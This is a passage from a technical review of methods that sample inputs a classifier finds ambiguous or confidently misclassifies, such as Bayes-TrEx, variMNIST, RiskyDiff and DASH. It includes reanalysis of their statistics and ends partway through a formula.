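| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |

Moderate truncation seems to help on both datasets, though it makes the pictures somewhat less varied. With only 25 pictures per setting, each percentage has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so the data do not show that 0.6 is better than 0.5.

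Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering $\psi$ separately for each starting picture until the result passed automatic checks. On MNIST, this gave 15 accepted pictures from 161 starting ones, compared with 20 from 455 at a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6. Variety was also higher, at 0.252.

A fixed truncation narrows the data prior used in posterior sampling. It would remove some bad pictures, but it could also remove unusual ones that people would accept, including rare handwriting that the classifier gets wrong. The user should therefore choose the truncation before sampling and report it as part of the prior.

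### Automatic checks and disagreement

Human judgement is slow, so Riccio and Tonella tested two programs meant to replace it. Both train a VAE on the classifier's training data and reject pictures that the VAE rebuilds badly. One sets the threshold for rebuilding error by comparing the training data with pictures from a different dataset. The other needs no second dataset and sets the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms.

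Averaged over the datasets, the programs' verdicts matched people's 78% of the time, but the programs made systematic errors. One of the five tools produced house numbers as plain black-and-white shapes. People accepted 61% of these images, but the programs rejected nearly all of them because they looked unlike the training photographs. On ImageNet, the programs accepted every picture, even some that people saw as meaningless patchworks. The programs would probably be even less useful for checking samples from a VAE prior, since a VAE is likely to reconstruct another VAE's blurred digits quite well.

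Ambiguous samples are also a problem, because Riccio and Tonella count a picture as valid only if a person can label it with confidence. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 would fail this test if people found it as ambiguous as the classifier did, even if someone had really written it.

A better question would allow partial answers. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on generated pictures with added snow or a cartoon style. It lets people label pictures as "class", "partly class" or "not class", and uses these labels to evaluate automatic filters. For a digit, one could ask separately whether the picture looks handwritten and which digits it could be.

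How a study treats disagreement between judges also matters. On house numbers, Riccio and Tonella's two judges agreed about validity for only 68% to 76% of the pictures, depending on the tool, and the validity rates leave out the rest. If the target is an evenly split prediction, the pictures left out may include the ones the sampler was supposed to find.

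## Finding ambiguous inputs

Booth and colleagues used Bayes-TrEx to look for images that were ambiguous between each pair of MNIST digits and each pair of Fashion-MNIST classes, or 45 pairs per dataset.

### Boundaries between digits and between clothes

The data prior was a VAE. For comparison, Booth and colleagues searched the 10,000 test images of each dataset for ones where two classes each had a confidence between 40% and 60%.

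| Data | Pairs with ambiguous samples | Pairs with ambiguous test images | Number of ambiguous test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 38 of 45 | 10 of 45 | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 162 |

The 12 test digits cover ten pairs, so at least eight pairs have only one example, too few to show a pattern. Fashion-MNIST has many more ambiguous test images but only two more pairs, probably because a few kinds of clothing, such as shirts and pullovers, look alike.

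The samples matched their targets closely. For 1 and 7, the average confidence was 0.49 in each digit, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. For T-shirts and dresses, it was 0.48 in each class. The samples for 1 and 7 in the January 2020 study had an average deviation of 6.22%, whereas the new figures correspond to less than 1%.

Booth and colleagues note that these images are ambiguous to the classifier, but that a person could easily classify some of them. Those images are useful for finding faults. If a picture is obviously a 7 and the classifier assigns 50% confidence to 1, the classifier is probably not using some feature that people use.

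The sampler found no ambiguous inputs for seven pairs of digits, including 0 and 7, or for 17 pairs of clothing classes, possibly because some classes have no common boundary. If we gradually change a 0 into a 7, the classifier may predict a 9 partway through and never split its prediction evenly between 0 and 7.

Clothing poses a further difficulty because realistic ambiguity is impossible between most Fashion-MNIST classes, according to *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), which introduces AmbiGuess, a generator of ambiguous test images. In a manual review of 300 digits generated by AmbiGuess, only a few were clearly unambiguous or invalid. For clothes, the criterion had to be whether people would find a picture ambiguous even if no such garment could exist. The same probably applies to many of the 28 pairs that Bayes-TrEx found, since a VAE can blend a bag with a boot even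 though no such item exists.

Booth and colleagues also looked for digits that the classifier would assign to each of the ten classes with about 10% confidence. The samples were very blurry and did not look realistic. They point out that this is unsurprising, because even a person would struggle to write a digit that looked equally like all ten.

### From one class to another in steps

The target can also be an uneven split between two classes. Booth and colleagues moved it from full confidence in the digit 8 to full confidence in the digit 9 in steps of 0.1, and did the same from T-shirt to trousers. They sampled separately for each of the 11 targets so, unlike progressive exaggeration, the series does not show a single image gradually changing.

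Between 8 and 9, the lower loop generally shrank until it became a stroke. Between T-shirt and trousers, most samples had short sleeves at the top and two separate legs at the bottom. The legs were already present when the target was 0.9 for T-shirt and 0.1 for trousers. The classifier therefore seems to treat legs as evidence for trousers, and sleeves and a wide top as evidence for a T-shirt. One could confirm this by erasing the gap between the legs and running the classifier again.

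The table gives the average confidences for some of the targets.

| Target | 8 and 9 | T-shirt and trousers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.002 and 0.990 | 0.001 and 0.995 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.030 and 0.936 | 0.026 and 0.950 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.170 and 0.788 | 0.166 and 0.791 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.477 and 0.477 | 0.436 and 0.459 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.788 and 0.167 | 0.790 and 0.177 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.926 and 0.039 | 0.936 and 0.029 |

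Most averages are slightly below their targets because the other eight classes have a target of zero. Confidence in those classes cannot be negative, so any error there lowers the confidence in the two chosen classes. At the even split between T-shirt and trousers, the other classes received more than 10% of the confidence. Some of this may have gone to dresses, which have a similar outline.

The targets with 0.1 and 0.9 have a different problem. The smaller confidence should be 0.1, but it averages between 0.026 and 0.039. Booth and colleagues do not explain this, but the relaxed likelihood probably does. Suppose the target is 0.1 for 8 and 0.9 for 9, and the classifier is certain that a picture is a 9. Both confidences then miss by 0.1, so with $\sigma=0.05$ the full Gaussian score is

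$$
\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.1^2+0.1^2}{2\times 0.05^2}\right)=\exp(-4)\approx 0.018
$$

of its maximum. If obvious 9s are more than about 55 times as common as pictures near the target, they will make up most of the samples. For a target of 0.2 and 0.8, the same picture misses by twice as much and its score drops to $\exp(-16)$, or about one ten-millionth, so obvious 9s hardly matter.

The standard deviation of the confidence in 9 was 0.051 for the 0.9 target and about 0.040 for targets between 0.2 and 0.8. We would expect this larger spread if the samples for the 0.9 target mixed near-certain 9s with pictures close to the target. The same thing happens in the two-class example, where asking for 0.9 in class A and 0.1 in class B gives an average confidence in B of only about 0.06. Halving $\sigma$ would lower the score of an obvious 9 to $\exp(-16)$ for the 0.9 target too.

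### When the sampler finds nothing

Booth and colleagues rarely found ambiguous images when they used a GAN as the prior. They considered two explanations. The GAN's latent space might have been too difficult for the sampler, or the classifier might rarely make ambiguous predictions on sharp, realistic images.

To decide between them, they kept the GAN and trained a new classifier to be ambivalent on purpose. For an image of digit $y$, the training target $\mathbf p_y$ was 0.5 for $y$, 0.5 for the next digit, and zero for the rest, with 0 following 9. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this target and the prediction,

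$$
\ell(y,f(x))=\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbf p_y,\,f(x)\big).
$$

The classifier should then split its prediction evenly between 0 and 1 for every ordinary 0, between 1 and 2 for every ordinary 1, and so on. The sampler succeeded for all ten pairs. Booth and colleagues concluded that the second explanation was correct.

The experiment rules out a general failure, since the sampler can move through this GAN's latent space and reach an ambiguous prediction. But the new classifier made the search much easier. If the GAN produces all digits equally often, about one picture in ten is a 0, so ten random draws would usually be enough to find a match for 0 and 1. With the ordinary classifier, the matching pictures might be one in a million, in a thin layer surrounded by regions where the gradient is almost zero. The sampler's success with the new classifier doesn't show that it would find this layer.

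Some ambiguous images probably also exist under the GAN prior, because the generator and the classifier are both continuous functions. If we move in a straight line from a latent vector that the classifier labels 1 to one that it labels 7, the predicted class must change somewhere along the way. At that point, the two leading classes have equal confidence, usually close to half each unless a third class is also near the top. So the failure means that ambiguous images are rare or hard to reach, rather than absent. Some of them may be malformed marks instead of digits, since following a straight line doesn't guarantee that the images along it look like digits.

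We can find a point near the decision boundary with little computation. We start with a line whose ends have different labels, run the classifier at the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeat. After 20 repetitions, the remaining interval is about a millionth of the original length. We could then start Markov chains there and see whether they stay near the boundary. To estimate how common ambiguous pictures are, we could make a million direct draws, which take about 12 minutes with a GAN.

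*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mimicry, a search tool of this kind that later served as a baseline for HyNeA. Mimicry starts from a GAN image that the classifier labels correctly and takes the class with the second-highest confidence as its target. It then mixes the image's latent vector with one from the target class, using a separate weight for each layer of the generator, and adjusts the weights to move the image closer to the boundary. On five datasets, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it got closer to the boundary than two earlier tools. A GAN can therefore produce images near a classifier's boundary if the search targets the boundary directly. But a mixed latent vector may be improbable under the prior, so the result does not show that the GAN often produces such images when latent vectors are sampled from the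 prior.

A lack of ambiguous images is also weak evidence that a classifier is overconfident. If it is almost certain about clear digits and almost always right about them, its confidence is justified. In January 2020, Booth and colleagues had attributed the small number of distinct GAN samples to overconfidence.

On CLEVR, Bayes-TrEx found no ambiguous scenes, even though the prior was a hand-written program. The classifier was right only about 60% of the time, and Booth and colleagues suggest it was probably overconfident. Overconfidence is a more plausible explanation here than for MNIST, since a classifier with such low accuracy should often be unsure. Comparing its confidence with its accuracy on ordinary scenes would still give better evidence than a failed search. If one scene in a thousand were ambiguous, even 500 independent draws, the usual length of a CLEVR run, would include none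 61% of the time. The ambivalent-classifier experiment used only digits, so it doesn't show whether the sampler could have found ambiguous scenes on CLEVR.

### Showing boundary images to people

An image that is ambiguous to a classifier may be clear to people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*. They generated digits with a diffusion model guided by five classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a vision transformer.

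They used two guidance losses. Uncertainty guidance uses one classifier and the cross-entropy loss from classifier guidance, $H(\mathbf p, f(x))$, with an even split between two digits, such as 3 and 7, as the target. Controversial guidance uses two classifiers and asks for confident disagreement, with the first predicting 3 and the second predicting 7:

$$
\mathcal L = H(\mathbf p_1, f_1(x)) + H(\mathbf p_2, f_2(x)) .
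$$

Only the first loss asks for an ambiguous input in the sense used so far. With the second, each classifier may be certain.

Wei and colleagues also wanted the images to look like digits. In a preliminary experiment, people answered the question "Is this image a digit?" for about 20,000 generated images. Wei and colleagues trained a network to predict these answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's. They used this network to guide the generator and to reject poor images. They also kept an uncertainty image only if both leading digits had a confidence above 0.4, and a controversial image only if each classifier gave its intended digit a confidence above 0.9.

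They then asked 400 people which digit they saw, with all ten digits as possible answers. After excluding people who did badly on ordinary MNIST digits, they had 116,715 answers from 246 participants for 19,943 images. This dataset is called variMNIST. The table shows how Wei and colleagues classified the answers for each image.

| Outcome | Answers for either target digit | Answers for the less popular target |
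|---|---|---|
| Success | At least 80% | At least 10% |
| Bias | At least 80% | Less than 10% |
| Failure | Less than 80% | Any share |

Success and bias together made up nearly 80% of the images, so people usually saw one of the two intended digits. They did not necessarily find the images ambiguous, because "bias" covers images on which nearly everybody agreed.

Even the standard for "success" is easy to meet. Each image received about six answers on average. If five people choose 3 and one chooses 7, then 7 gets 17% of the answers and the image counts as a success. If everyone saw an obvious 3 but had a 3% chance of pressing 7 by mistake, about one image in six would still be a success. Many of the successes may be real, but six answers are too few to distinguish a slightly ambiguous digit from a clear one that someone mislabeled by accident.

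The differences between pairs of digits are more convincing, because random slips would affect all pairs about equally. The success rate was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, and below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. People also took longer to answer when they disagreed more. The rank correlation was 0.55 between response time and the entropy of the answers, which is zero if everyone agrees and higher the more evenly the answers spread over the digits. Random slips would not obviously produce this correlation, so at least some of the images seem to have made people hesitate.

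Controversial guidance had a higher success rate than uncertainty guidance, so using two classifiers that confidently disagree may be a better way to find images that divide people than using one uncertain classifier. One possible reason is that an even split often reflects a peculiarity of one network. An image that leads two different networks to confident but opposite answers is more likely to contain real evidence for both digits.

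### How well the classifier's doubt matches people's

Wei and colleagues also compared the entropy of each classifier's prediction with the entropy of people's answers. For VGG, a small convolutional network, the rank correlation was 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after they fine-tuned VGG on the answers, mixed with ordinary MNIST images.

The first correlation shows that VGG's uncertainty was almost useless for predicting which of these images would divide people. It might do better on ordinary digits. Wei and colleagues had chosen many of the images for the predictions the networks gave on them, so VGG's entropy can hardly vary among, for example, the uncertainty images made with VGG, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. The rise to 0.74 shows that the images contain information about human doubt that the original network's confidences did not reflect. But fine-tuning produces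 a different classifier with different boundaries, so we still have to sample from the original's level set if we want to understand the original.

People's answers may split evenly between 3 and 7 because each person is unsure, or because half clearly see a 3 and the other half a 7. To study these individual differences, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each participant. These models predicted their own participant's answers about 5 percentage points more accurately on average than the group model did, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 participants.

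In a further experiment, 18 people each answered 500 questions. Wei and colleagues then used a model of each person to make images that two people should read as different digits. The success rate rose by about 3 percentage points over the first round. Among the successes, the share in which both people chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points. Some of the disagreement seems to come from stable personal differences, though the small gain in success suggests that they are hard to exploit.

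Wei and colleagues repeated the main study with photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes. They used controversial guidance to generate a compressed description of an image, which a second diffusion model turned into a picture. The classifiers were versions of CLIP with an added linear layer. People disagreed more readily about these pictures than about digits, and the most successful pairs were bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. Fine-tuning on the group's answers raised the accuracy of predicted answers by about 4%, and fine-tuning on each person's answers added about 2%. They did not test images that a single classifier splits evenly between classes.

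The same group applied a similar method to facial expressions in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They collected 22,450 answers from 66 people for 1,678 generated faces, about 13 per face. A face counted as a success if each of the two intended emotions got more than 25% of the answers and the two together got more than 60%. This is a better test of balance because one mistaken answer can no longer produce a success. But the main result, nearly 80%, again combines success with bias.

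Their guidance loss also has a weakness. As printed, it multiplies the target by the prediction instead of using cross-entropy, so with a target of half anger and half fear it equals

$$
-\tfrac12\big(f_{\text{anger}}(x)+f_{\text{fear}}(x)\big).
$$

A face gets the same score whether the classifier assigns all the probability to anger or splits it evenly between the two emotions. Any balance between them has to come from the later filter, which kept a face only if both emotions had activations above the 75th percentile for real photographs.

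### Where people and classifiers switch

Another way to compare people with classifiers is to change an image gradually and record where each switches from one class to the other. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) did this with pictures between a duck and a rabbit in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*. They mixed the encoded texts "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and gave the mixture to Stable Diffusion. They generated 300 images, using ten random starts for each combination of five values of $\alpha$ and six guidance weights. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues also ran eight ImageNet classifiers on the images.

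At a guidance weight of 7.5, people switched from "duck" to "rabbit" at $\alpha=0.48$ on average. The eight classifiers switched between 0.40 and 0.455, so they predicted "rabbit" for mixtures that people still tended to call ducks. All eight also switched more abruptly than people at this weight, although AlexNet switched more gradually than people at the highest weights.

These figures let us estimate what people would make of a classifier's even split. ResNet-50, a widely used network, switched at about 0.42. The slope of the human curve was 6.37 at its midpoint, which corresponds to

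$$
P(\text{rabbit}\mid\alpha)\approx\frac{1}{1+\exp(-25.5\,(\alpha-0.48))} .
$$

At $\alpha=0.42$, this gives about 18%. A typical participant would therefore answer "duck" about four times out of five for images where ResNet-50 assigns the two classes equal probability.

The comparison depends partly on how Hu and colleagues converted the classifiers' outputs. They averaged the confidences over two ImageNet classes for ducks and three for rabbits, then rescaled the two averages to add up to one. An image with 1% confidence in each of these five classes would count as an even split, even though the classifier gave the other 95% to other classes. The two duck classes are "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", so a generated duck of another kind might get too little confidence and make the classifier appear to favour rabbits. With elephants in place of ducks, the classifiers' switching points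 were again further from the middle than people's, but the shift was smaller.

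## Finding confident mistakes and testing on unfamiliar data

Ambiguous inputs show where a classifier has low confidence. Researchers can also use the same sampler to search for inputs that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence, including pictures of objects that were not in its training data.

### Removing a class from the prior

Booth and colleagues searched for confident mistakes with Bayes-TrEx. The procedure has four steps:

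1. Choose a class and remove it from the data prior, by editing the renderer or retraining the generator.
2. Set the target confidence in the removed class to 1 and draw samples.
3. Run the classifier on the samples and keep those above a chosen confidence, such as 0.85.
4. Look at the samples that remain. Each is a confident mistake unless the generator has produced the removed class after all.

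Without the first step, the classifier would be right about nearly all the samples. When Booth and colleagues used GANs trained on all ten classes to sample digits and clothes that were classified confidently, none of the examples they showed were misclassified. The table shows the range of average confidences over the classes, with and without the removal.

| Data | All classes in the prior | Target class removed |
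|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.953 to 0.990 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.983 to 0.999 | 0.886 to 0.971, but no success for trousers |

The mistakes have slightly lower confidence than the ordinary samples, as we would expect from the two-class example. In that example, class B was missing from the prior, and the posterior peaked at about 96% confidence in B because inputs with higher confidence were too rare.

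Many of the mistakes made sense. The classifier labeled some thin 8s as 1s and some styles of 6 and 9 as 4s, as a person might. Most clothing mistakes involved similar items, such as sneakers and ankle boots, but the classifier also labeled chunky shoes as bags. That mistake is more useful to find because a developer would be unlikely to guess it.

The sampler never reached the target for trousers. This may be because hardly any other garment has a similar outline, or because the chains got stuck. Sampling directly from the GAN would help show which explanation is right, as with the ambiguous digits.

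### A cube that is not there

On CLEVR, Booth and colleagues ran the search for four targets and later added cones, a shape the classifier had not seen in training. The table gives the average confidence in the target and its standard deviation.

| Target | Target shape removed | Target shape removed, cones added |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 0.929 ± 0.062 | 0.983 ± 0.014 |
| One cylinder | 0.972 ± 0.021 | 0.959 ± 0.031 |
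| One sphere | 0.843 ± 0.266 | 0.969 ± 0.022 |
| Two cylinders | 0.545 ± 0.230 | Not reported |
| Five cubes | Not reported | 0.921 ± 0.029 |

The large spread for one sphere is roughly what we would see if one of the ten runs had stayed near zero and the others had averaged about 0.93. Two cylinders did much worse, with an average confidence of 0.545. At that confidence, the relaxed likelihood is only about $\exp(-41)$ of its maximum, so converged chains would almost certainly have moved on to the confident mistakes that some samples reached. The average therefore suggests that many chains had not converged after 500 steps. It also shows why the third step of the procedure matters, since a scene with a confidence of 0.545 is not a confident mistake.

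After finding a mistake, we can look for its cause. For the scene of cylinders and spheres described at the start, Booth and colleagues made a saliency map with SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of a picture. The map highlighted a shiny red cylinder. Removing it lowered the classifier's confidence that the scene contained one cube from 93.5% to 29.0%, while removing each of the other four objects in turn had less effect. The cylinder was therefore the main cause but probably not the only one, because 29.0% is still high for a scene with no cube.

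In another scene, which contained only cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was one sphere. The map highlighted a small red cylinder, and removing it lowered the confidence to 0.1%. But the map can mislead. In a scene with cones, it mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, and removing either left the prediction unchanged. The actual cause was a grey cone that the map barely marked.

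With a renderer, the removal test is therefore the better choice. A scene with five objects needs five new pictures, which take about 20 seconds at the speed Booth and colleagues measured. One could also change only the red cylinder's colour or shine to learn which property makes the classifier mistake it for a cube. The removal test is harder with photographs, because removing an object means inventing the background behind it.

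### Confident mistakes in the test set

A developer could also look for confident mistakes in the test set, as Booth and colleagues did for comparison. Among the 15,000 scenes in the CLEVR test set, they found 28 confident mistakes for the four targets, including 15 for one cylinder, eight for one cube and none for two cylinders. Sampling was therefore most useful for two cylinders, where it found a kind of mistake that the test set lacked.

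On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they looked at the pictures and found that many of the apparent mistakes had wrong labels.

| Data | Mistakes found | Inspected | Wrong label | Real mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84 | 84 | 60 | 24 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 802 | 93 | 42 | 51 |

For example, eight of the MNIST images had the label 2, but Booth and colleagues judged all eight to be clear examples of other digits, mostly 7s. Sixty wrong labels seems a lot for a heavily studied test set, and some of the digits may be hard to read. For Fashion-MNIST, the main text gives 42 wrong labels, but the appendix gives 52. The main text is probably right, because a separate table lists 51 real mistakes, and 42 and 51 add up to 93.

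The paper is also inconsistent about how confident these mistakes were. The main text describes all 84 and 802 as having at least 85% confidence, while the appendix gives the same numbers as the total mistakes at any confidence. The appendix seems more plausible for clothes, since 802 mistakes in 10,000 images would mean an accuracy of about 92%, which is normal for a small network on this dataset. If the appendix is right, the test sets contain even fewer confident mistakes than the table suggests.

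Wrong labels can affect the sampler too. If the 60,000 training images of MNIST had wrong labels at the same rate as the test set, about 360 would be mislabeled, or a few dozen per digit. The training data for a GAN trained on "everything except 8s" would include a few 8s mislabeled as other digits. If the GAN learned to generate them, the sampler would be very likely to find them, because it searches for images that the classifier confidently classifies as 8s.

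### Objects missing from the training data

A classifier in use will eventually encounter an unfamiliar kind of input. Booth and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on pedestrians, cyclists and cars that then encounters a tandem bicycle. The tests with cones imitate this situation. The classifier confidently classified cones as cubes, cylinders and spheres, and it predicted five cubes in scenes that contained none.

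Adding cones raised the average confidence for one cube and one sphere, which suggests that the new shape made these mistakes easier to find. But one of the scenes shown for this test contained no cone, so even when a scene does contain cones, they may not have caused the mistake. Removing the cones would show whether they did.

Booth and colleagues trained digit and clothing classifiers on five classes each, and GANs on the other five. The classifiers' average confidence in the samples was between 0.976 and 0.995 for every target. The clothing classifier had learned pullovers, dresses, sandals, shirts and ankle boots. It confidently labelled some sneakers as sandals or ankle boots, which is understandable, but it also labelled various bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots.

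None of these answers could have been correct, since the classifier had no label for a bag. The best it could do was give each of its five classes a probability of about 20%. The samples show that it sometimes gives one class a high probability instead, but they don't show how often this happens.

Booth and colleagues contrast the bags with a confusion matrix, a table that shows which classes the classifier predicts for test images of each true class. The matrix shows no bags classified as ankle boots, which they take as evidence that sampling reveals problems that the test set doesn't. However, the matrix appears to describe the ordinary ten-class classifier, which had trained on bags. A fairer comparison would run the five-class classifier on the 1,000 bags in the test set. If it confidently labels some of them as ankle boots, the test set would have revealed the problem without sampling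 and shown how common it is.

### From house numbers to handwriting

The last test used familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. Booth and colleagues trained one classifier on photographs of house numbers and applied it to handwritten digits, where it was 61% accurate. They trained a second with adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), which raised accuracy on handwritten digits to 71%. ADDA uses unlabelled images from the new domain to adjust a network until a discriminator can no longer distinguish the internal features of those images from those of images in the old domain.

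To see how the two classifiers behaved when confident, Booth and colleagues sampled from a GAN trained on MNIST, with a target confidence of 1 for each digit. The prior included every digit this time, so the predictions could be right or wrong. The researchers labelled 100 samples for each classifier by hand, ten per digit. The ADDA classifier was right on 72% of its samples and the baseline on 80%. They concluded that ADDA had made the classifier more overconfident, even though it was more accurate overall.

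The difference is 0.08. If the samples are independent, its standard error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times0.28}{100}+\frac{0.80\times0.20}{100}}\approx 0.06 ,
$$

so the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.20. The data are compatible with no difference at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.08, one would need about 440 independent samples per classifier.

The samples may not be independent either. In the examples displayed for ADDA, every picture that the classifier confidently called a 1 was a 0. This could be a systematic error, or one chain could have stayed in a single region of the latent space. If the ten labelled 1s were all wrong too, they would account for ten of ADDA's 28 mistakes, and its accuracy on the other nine digits would be 80%. In the extreme case where all ten pictures of a digit are right or wrong together, each classifier contributes only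 ten independent observations, and the standard error grows to about 0.19.

It is much safer to conclude that both classifiers seem badly overconfident on handwriting, at least on the GAN's version of it, though we cannot tell which is worse. The average confidence that Booth and colleagues report for these samples is above 0.99 for every digit. A classifier with justified confidence would make about one mistake in 100 or fewer, but these two made 20 and 28.

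The ordinary test set could probably settle the question. Booth and colleagues already had labels for the 10,000 handwritten digits they used to measure the 61% and 71%. They could have counted each classifier's mistakes on the images it classified confidently. With 5,000 such images per classifier, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 0.6 percentage points.

### Why a mistake is not an error rate

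When the sampler looks for mistakes, the share of mistakes among its samples measures how well the search worked, not how often the classifier is wrong. In the two-class example, suppose again that the prior contains only class A, N(−2, 1), and that the target is a confidence of 1 in class B with $\sigma=0.05$. About 99.8% of the posterior samples have a confidence in B of at least 0.85, but only 0.75% of inputs drawn from the prior do.

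The two figures are related. Let $L(x)$ be the relaxed likelihood, scaled to a maximum of one, and let $C$ be its average under the prior. The posterior density is $p(x)L(x)/C$, so dividing by $L$ undoes the reweighting:

$$
P_{\text{prior}}\big(f(x)\ge 0.85\big) \;=\; C\;\,\mathbb E_{\text{posterior}}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{f(x)\ge 0.85\}}{L(x)}\right].
$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. In the example, the average on the right is about 2.07 and $C$ is about 0.0036, which gives the correct 0.75%.

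MCMC does not provide $C$. In theory, the samples are enough to estimate it, because $1/C$ equals the posterior average of $1/L(x)$. But this average depends on inputs that the classifier is certain are A, where $1/L$ is about $\exp(200)$. A chain of ordinary length misses all of these inputs, so the estimated error rate is far too high.

Counting confident mistakes among direct draws from the prior avoids the problem. In 10,000 draws, we would expect 75 confident mistakes, which would give an estimate of 0.75% with a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. Generating 10,000 pictures takes about seven seconds with a GAN, but more than ten hours with the CLEVR renderer.

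When mistakes are rarer or the generator is slower, we can use importance sampling, which needs fewer draws. We draw inputs from another distribution $q$ that produces many mistakes and has a known density, and count each mistake as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. In the example, $q$ could be N(0.43, 1), which is centred on the threshold for 85% confidence. A mistake at $x=0.8$ then counts as about 0.02, because such inputs are about 50 times as common under $q$ as under the prior. With this $q$, 1,000 draws give as accurate an estimate as about 47,000 draws from the prior.

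We can use the posterior samples to choose $q$, for example by fitting a Gaussian to the latent vectors of the mistakes. But if the chains missed some kind of mistake, $q$ may almost never produce it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Taking a tenth of the draws from the original prior reduces this risk.

We can also estimate $C$ in stages. We start with a very large $\sigma$, for which $L$ is close to one everywhere and so is $C$, and then reduce $\sigma$ in small steps. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the likelihoods before and after a step, the average of $L_2/L_1$ over posterior samples for $L_1$ is the factor by which $C$ changes. Multiplying these factors gives $C$ for the final $\sigma$. This works only if the MCMC chain converges at every stage.

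All three methods estimate how often the classifier is confidently wrong on the generator's pictures. If people reject some of the apparent mistakes, we have to exclude those mistakes from the count. If the prior contains only scenes without cubes, we also have to multiply the estimate by the share of such scenes in real use.

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) measure how often a classifier breaks a written requirement, such as that a picture of an animal with the features of a bird must get the label of some bird. They fine-tune an image generator on training pictures that meet the requirement's condition, here that the animal has the features of a bird. They then generate new pictures without looking at the classifier's output and report the share on which the classifier breaks the requirement. Automatic checks found that 91.9% of the generated pictures met the conditions,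 averaged over 19 requirements. If the other 8% all counted as failures, even a perfect classifier would appear to fail 8% of the time. The study therefore also uses human judges to estimate how many failures are false alarms.

### Recent searches for classifier errors

Newer studies use diffusion models to search for mistakes on photographs. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, introduced RiskyDiff, which works in three steps:

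1. It draws a random CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that summarises an image's content, from a bell curve fitted to real images of the chosen class. A small network predicts whether the classifier will fail on such an image, and RiskyDiff keeps only the embeddings for which it predicts failure.
2. A diffusion model turns the embedding and the class name into an image. At each denoising step, RiskyDiff estimates the finished image and changes it in the direction that makes the classifier less likely to recognise the class.
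3. A second guidance term favours images that CLIP considers similar to the class name, so that a cat does not turn into a tiger.

Yu and colleagues generated 20 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Four classifiers got between 68% and 72% of the images made for them wrong. These figures are not the classifiers' error rates on plausible photographs, as an experiment with ResNet-50 on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings, makes clear. Changing only the strength of the guidance in the second step had this effect:

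| Guidance strength | Share of images that ResNet-50 got wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 21.4% |
| 10 | 40.2% |
| 20 | 58.8% |
| 50 | 73.8% |

The classifier was the same in every row. RiskyDiff had already selected embeddings that seemed likely to cause mistakes, so even the first row is not a plain error rate. Yu and colleagues also noticed that at strengths above 20, many more images no longer showed the intended object.

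They did not have human judges measure how often this happened at strength 10, the setting they used for NICO++. But the other classifiers they tested got only 6% to 13% of the images made for ResNet-50 wrong. If many of the supposed cats had turned into tigers, these classifiers would probably have disagreed with the label too. Most of the 40.2% therefore seem to be mistakes specific to ResNet-50. Some may depend on details too small for a person to notice, since RiskyDiff follows the classifier's gradient. On ImageNet, the other classifiers got 39% to 43% wrong, which could mean either that the networks share weaknesses or that many labels were no longer right.

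Yu and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with the generated images added to the training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.7%. Ordinary images from the same diffusion model raised it to 79.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on the search for mistakes. On NICO++, ordinary images raised accuracy from 82.9% to 83.3%, while RiskyDiff's images raised it to 85.1%, so the search contributed more there.

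In *DILLEMA*, too, the labels were less reliable for misclassified pictures. Human judges accepted all but one of the 300 randomly chosen pictures but only 82.7% of 100 that a classifier had got wrong, so most of the apparent mistakes were still real.

A single mistake may also be a fluke. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) calls a failure systematic if the classifier errs much more often on images of a class that share some attribute than on images of the same class without it. To show that the red cylinder is a systematic failure, we would have to render many scenes with and without shiny cylinders and compare the error rates.

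The closest recent counterpart to the removed-class search comes from work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for images on which such a model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see an object that is not there. They adjusted the inputs of a diffusion model to minimise

$$
-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes}\mid x)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object}\mid x)\big).
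$$

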